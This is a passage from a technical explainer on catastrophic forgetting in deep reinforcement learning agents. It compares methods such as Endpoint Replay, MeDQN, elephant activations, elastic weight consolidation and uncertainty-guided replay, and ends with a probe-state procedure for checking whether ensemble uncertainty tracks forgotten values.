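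In one experiment, an agent trained on Pinball with a buffer of 10,000 transitions, then switched to a store one tenth the size. Performance dipped at first with every kind of store. It recovered quickly with Endpoint Replay, and the value errors eventually fell. When the store held isolated transitions, performance stayed lower and the errors kept growing, even when those transitions were a random sample of the agent's whole history.

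On 12 Atari games, Endpoint Replay with a store one tenth the size of a standard million-transition buffer matched or beat that buffer in seven games and did slightly worse in five. With a store one fiftieth the size, it did at least as well in only five games. The smaller store covers only about the last 110,000 steps, which may partly explain the weaker result.

Endpoint Replay imitates a large buffer of recent data, so it also loses old states eventually. The study measured returns and value errors but not uncertainty, though its explanation of unanchored targets suggests a risk for ensembles. If every network trains on the same isolated transitions, their predictions for state B could drift the same way and agree on a value that no data supports.

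### Holding predictions in place

Lan, Pan and their co-authors proposed a different remedy, MeDQN, which penalizes the network for moving away from the predictions of its frozen copy:

$$L = L_{DQN} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \left(Q(s,a;\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual DQN loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum includes every action in a state, even those the agent never takes. This is useful because a skilled agent's replay buffer contains very few wrong actions. The states for the penalty come from the buffer or, in small tasks, from random points within the range of states seen so far.

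With a buffer of only 32 transitions, MeDQN consistently preferred the best action in the Mountain Car state. It also scored higher than DQN with 10,000 transitions in all four small tasks tested. These are the average scores in simplified Seaquest:

| Buffer size | DQN | MeDQN with λ = 0 | MeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 25.8 |
| 10,000 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 27.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 |

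The penalty clearly helped with the two larger buffers. With the smallest, the improvement from 16.0 to 17.2 is small enough to be chance.

In five full Atari games, MeDQN with a replay buffer a tenth of the usual size beat DQN in three and matched it in the other two. But the researchers tuned MeDQN's penalty and update frequency and left DQN at its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours MeDQN. Panahi and colleagues found that a version of MeDQN did badly in Pinball. They suspect many of its randomly generated states were impossible, such as positions inside an obstacle.

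The penalty strength, λ, also needs tuning. With a small λ, the agent learned quickly but its performance later dropped, while a large λ made learning slower and steadier. Lan and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually during training, from 0.01 to 4 in Mountain Car.

MeDQN can slow the forgetting of states that are no longer in the data, but it may not stop it. The program regularly replaces the frozen copy, which resets the penalty to zero. If a prediction drifts by 0.05 in the same direction between replacements, it will have moved by 5 after 100 replacements, although the penalty never measured a gap larger than 0.05.

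The researchers tracked scores and, for one state, the preferred action, but they did not measure uncertainty. In an ensemble where each network has its own frozen copy, the penalty should slow changes in both the networks' values and the spread between them. That helps if the spread was already about right. If the networks already give similar wrong values, the penalty will tend to keep those values similar.

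### Making updates more local

One can also change the network so that an update on one state has less effect on others. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, replaced the activation function, which turns the input of each unit in the network into its output. A ReLU unit responds to every positive input, so changing its weights can affect many unrelated states. An elephant unit responds only to inputs near zero:

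$$\text{Elephant}(x) = \frac{h}{1 + |x/a|^d}$$

The function is a bell-shaped curve with height *h*, width *a* and steepness *d*. With the settings for the small tasks (*h* = 1, *a* = 0.2 and *d* = 4), the output falls from 1 at an input of 0 to 0.5 at 0.2, 0.06 at 0.4 and 0.002 at 1.

Interference between two states depends on the dot product of their gradients. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

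$$\sum_j \sigma(p_j)\,\sigma(q_j) + (x \cdot y + 1)\sum_j u_j^2\,\sigma'(p_j)\,\sigma'(q_j)$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two states, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the inputs they produce at hidden unit *j*. The activation function is σ, its slope is σ′, and $u_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight. Earlier methods made most of the outputs zero, which reduces only the first sum. The elephant function is also nearly flat away from its bump, so it reduces both sums. Training on one state should therefore barely change the predictions for very different ones.

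The researchers tested DQN on four small tasks with replay buffers that held 32 to 10,000 transitions. As the buffer shrank, agents with elephant units kept performing well, while agents with the other activation functions got much worse. In ten Atari games with a full million-transition buffer, elephant units also improved the combined scores of both DQN and Rainbow. In the game Amidar, the gradients of different training samples had dot products close to zero, as the theory predicts.

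The main drawback is that the width of the bump has to be tuned. The best value was about 0.1 in one Atari game and about 1.2 in another, and the paper gives no principled way to choose it. A narrower bump also reduces useful generalization.

These tests did not measure uncertainty either. If late training no longer changes the predictions for early states, the ensemble spread there shouldn't change much. But the spread could be misleadingly small for unfamiliar states. If an input falls outside nearly all the bumps, the units output almost zero in every network, and the networks may agree only because none of them responds to that state. This follows from the formula but still needs testing in a real ensemble.

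### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the remedy that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, limits changes to the weights themselves. After learning task A, the agent learns task B by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight *i* after task A, and $F_i$ is its *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the network's output on task A depends on that weight. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most for task A.

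EWC is closely related to epistemic uncertainty because the penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If the two tasks' data are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The posterior after task A is the prior for task B. EWC approximates that posterior as a separate normal distribution for each weight, with mean $\theta^*_{A,i}$ and variance $1/F_i$. When the data from task A determine a weight precisely, its variance is small and the penalty keeps it close to $\theta^*_{A,i}$.

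In the earlier linear example, training on the late state alone ruined the early prediction, which depends only on the first weight. EWC penalizes changes only to that weight. By the end of training, the first weight has returned to its starting value of 1 and the second has risen to 7, so the model fits both states without any early data.

In the ten-game Atari test, agents with EWC learned to play several games, but their total score stayed below that of ten separate DQNs. Besides EWC, the agents had a separate replay buffer and a few game-specific parameters for each game they recognized, and a network with about four times as many parameters as the standard one.

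To find out why EWC fell short, the researchers added noise to the weights of a network trained on Breakout. The network tolerated noise better when most of it went into weights with low Fisher information, so Fisher information was a useful estimate of each weight's importance. But when they added noise only where the Fisher information predicted no effect, the score fell as much as it had when most of the noise went into low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC probably underestimates the uncertainty in the weights.

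That wording is a little confusing because EWC gives a seemingly unimportant weight a large variance. The experiment shows that EWC was too confident about which weights were unimportant, not that every variance was too small.

Using EWC within a single game would be harder because there is no clear moment when task A ends. If the program fixed the weights' target values too early, it would protect poor estimates. EWC also has to store three numbers per weight instead of one. The noise test is useful for checking uncertainty about the weights, but it doesn't show whether an uncertainty estimate for a particular Q-value is right.

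### Sending the agent back to uncertain states

The remaining methods use an uncertainty estimate to decide where the agent should train. In *Query the Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) trained an agent to reach chosen points in a maze and repeatedly sent it to places where its uncertainty was high. The agent had three value networks, each with a small extra output that predicted the next state from the network's last hidden layer. The disagreement between the three predictions was the uncertainty estimate.

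They chose this design so that the estimate would depend on the agent's own networks. They argue that a separate ensemble can drift away from the agent, so its uncertainty stops reflecting what the agent has learned. But sharing layers doesn't completely solve the problem. The layout of a maze doesn't change when the policy does, so the three outputs could all predict the next state correctly while the value networks share a large error.

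The agent reached perfect test performance in fewer steps than the two main alternatives, although one came close in the longest mazes. The researchers also mapped value error and uncertainty across one maze during training. Both generally fell, but uncertainty occasionally rose again, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting. This evidence of rising uncertainty is direct, but it comes from only one run in a simple maze.

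Using the disagreement between Q-values instead of between next-state predictions made performance much worse. The proposed explanation is that Q-values are noisier because they depend on future rewards as well as the next state.

Adding a little random noise to the uncertainty estimates ruined performance. The researchers take this as proof that the method depends on very precise estimates, but their selection rule may be partly responsible. It rescales uncertainty to between 0 and 1 and, with the published settings, rejects every state below about 0.94. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 could easily change which states pass, even if the original ranking was only roughly right.

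### Choosing what to replay

Uncertainty can also determine which stored transitions the network trains on most. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced the TD error in prioritized replay with

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2 + \mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\delta$ is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the target, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the estimated aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing by $\mathcal{A}$ gives lower priority to transitions whose targets are mostly noise.

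They added δ because an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the predictions of five networks drifted together from 10 to 14 while their variance stayed at 0.02. If the target is 10 and the aleatoric variance is 4, the priority is 0.0025 without δ and 0.81 with it. However, if the predicted value of the next state also drifts up by 4, the target rises to 13.96 and the priority drops to about 0.003. The formula can therefore detect some shared errors, but not those that also affect the targets.

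On 57 Atari games, with only three runs per game, this method had a higher median score than the alternatives, including the same ensemble with ordinary TD-error priorities. The extra networks increased the time per iteration by about 12% on a GPU and 60% on a CPU. The researchers compared their priorities with the true error in a simple betting task, where they knew the right answer, but on Atari they compared only scores.

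Rajakrishnan and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which the program stores a transition twice if the agent receives a positive reward and its epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold. They designed the threshold to decline during training, but the program adjusts it to recent uncertainty. They expect uncertainty to fall too, so that the program eventually stops storing duplicates.

Over ten trials per task, the better version of the new method averaged 258 in simplified Space Invaders, compared with 222 for the agent it was built on, and 28 in Seaquest, compared with 20. The new method did no better than the original agent in Freeway and did worse in Mountain Car, where it scored −188 or −190 depending on the settings, compared with −172.

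In Mountain Car, the standard reward is −1 at every step, so no transition earns a positive reward and the rule should never store a duplicate. The difference of 16 to 18 points there probably comes from chance or other details of training, which makes small differences in the other tasks harder to trust. The study compared only rewards and did not test whether uncertainty fell for a fixed set of states.

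### Exploration noise for a robot

Uncertainty can also control how much an agent explores. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) used PPO to train a 450-million-parameter policy for a simulated robot on seven tasks at once, adding random noise to the robot's movements. The policy's average success rate was already 65% before this training.

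The controller chose the noise level using a measure of unfamiliarity, the estimated value of the situation, and the disagreement between five value estimates. It set the noise to 0.12 in familiar situations where the policy seemed competent, and to 0.42 in unfamiliar situations where the policy seemed weak. It was compared with a fixed noise level of 0.25 and with noise that the network learned to set. A task counted as lost if its success rate, averaged over the last five tests, fell below half its starting level.

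| Noise | Tasks lost in each of three runs | Average success in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4, 1, 0 | 32%, 47%, 51% |
| Learned | 4, 6, 5 | 32%, 17%, 26% |
| Controlled by uncertainty | 0, 0, 0 | 59%, 56%, 59% |

Less noise doesn't easily explain this. The controller's noise averaged about 0.24, and when noise was fixed at a lower level, 0.15, one run retained every task but another lost two.

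The result is promising, but three runs per method are too few to rule out chance. Overall, the policy was no better than before training. On eight tasks from other benchmarks, the controller brought no clear improvement and did worse on two of them. The researchers point out that the signals they used to set the noise are not calibrated measures of confidence. They also did not show that the signals rose when the robot forgot something.

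### When the estimate misses the forgetting

Methods that direct training with uncertainty have a circular weakness. To repair forgetting, they need an estimate that rises when the agent forgets. If it stays low, they have no reason to return to the affected states. They also need access to those states:

| Method | Where it can act |
|---|---|
| Query the Agent | States in the replay buffer that the agent can still reach |
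| Uncertainty-prioritized replay | Transitions still in the replay buffer |
| Storing uncertain transitions twice | The agent's latest transition, if it earned a reward |
| Uncertainty-controlled noise | The robot's current situation |

These methods can even make hidden forgetting worse. Suppose the predictions for two states are both 4 too high, but the networks' standard deviation is 1 in the first state and 0.14 in the second. If the program replays states in proportion to the standard deviation, it trains on the first about seven times as often as the second, even though the errors are equally large. Mixing in some uniformly sampled data would reduce the problem if the buffer still contains the second state.

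Recent training error cannot replace an estimate that detects forgetting. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, combined five kinds of DQN and gave more weight to those with the smallest recent losses. They tested this in Atari games whose rules changed every 200,000 steps. A small recent loss can show which network suits the current rules, but a network that has forgotten everything else can also have a small loss on current data.

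### A check with probe states

An engineer who wants to know whether any of these methods works needs to test the same states throughout training. In a simulator that can restore saved states, the check could work like this:

1. Save a few hundred probe states from several stages of training. Include ordinary early-episode states, later ones, and states that only the early, clumsy policies reached.
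2. At each checkpoint, start an episode from every probe state with random exploration off, and record the return.
3. Compare the predicted Q-value of the first action with the discounted return that follows.
4. Record the preferred action and the ensemble spread in each probe state.

The results for each group should stay separate, and the probe states must stay out of the training data. Standard CartPole has no randomness after the start, so one episode per state is enough, but most games need several. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested one unchanged set of weights four times, and its success rate ranged from 55% to 63%, so a difference of 8 percentage points between checkpoints may be due to chance.

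The table shows how to read the main combinations, compared with an earlier checkpoint that did well and had accurate predictions.

| Return | Value error | Preferred action | Spread | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Small | Same | Low | The agent has kept what it learned |
| Same | Small | Different | Low | The actions are probably about equally good |
| Same | Large | Same | Low | The values are wrong but the policy still works, and the spread misses the error |
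| Lower | Large | Different | High | The agent has got worse, and the spread reflects the error |
| Lower | Large | Different | Low | The agent has got worse, and the spread gives no warning |
| Lower | Small | Different | Low | The agent accurately predicts the results of a worse choice |
| Lower | Small | Same | Low | The fault probably lies in later states |
| Same | Small | Same | High | The spread may be a false alarm |

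When the return has fallen but the value error is small, the network may correctly predict that its current policy will do badly but have lost the values of better actions. Checking only the predictions can miss this loss. To detect it, the engineer can also force the earlier checkpoint's preferred action at the start of a few episodes and compare the returns.

Spread is "low" when it is small relative to the error, so a spread that has doubled since the last checkpoint can still be far too small. A high return alone would not show this.

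These measurements show what changed, but if the errors grow, finding the cause still requires the earlier comparison of copies trained with and without old data.

Saving the best checkpoint is a sensible way to recover a lost score, but the score depends only on the actions the agent chooses in the states it visits. If every network in an ensemble overestimates the value of every action by the same amount, neither the score nor the spread reveals the error. The best checkpoint can also have large errors in states that a good policy avoids, and those errors could matter as soon as something forces the agent into those states. The engineer should therefore test the restored checkpoint on the probe states too before trusting its uncertainty estimates.
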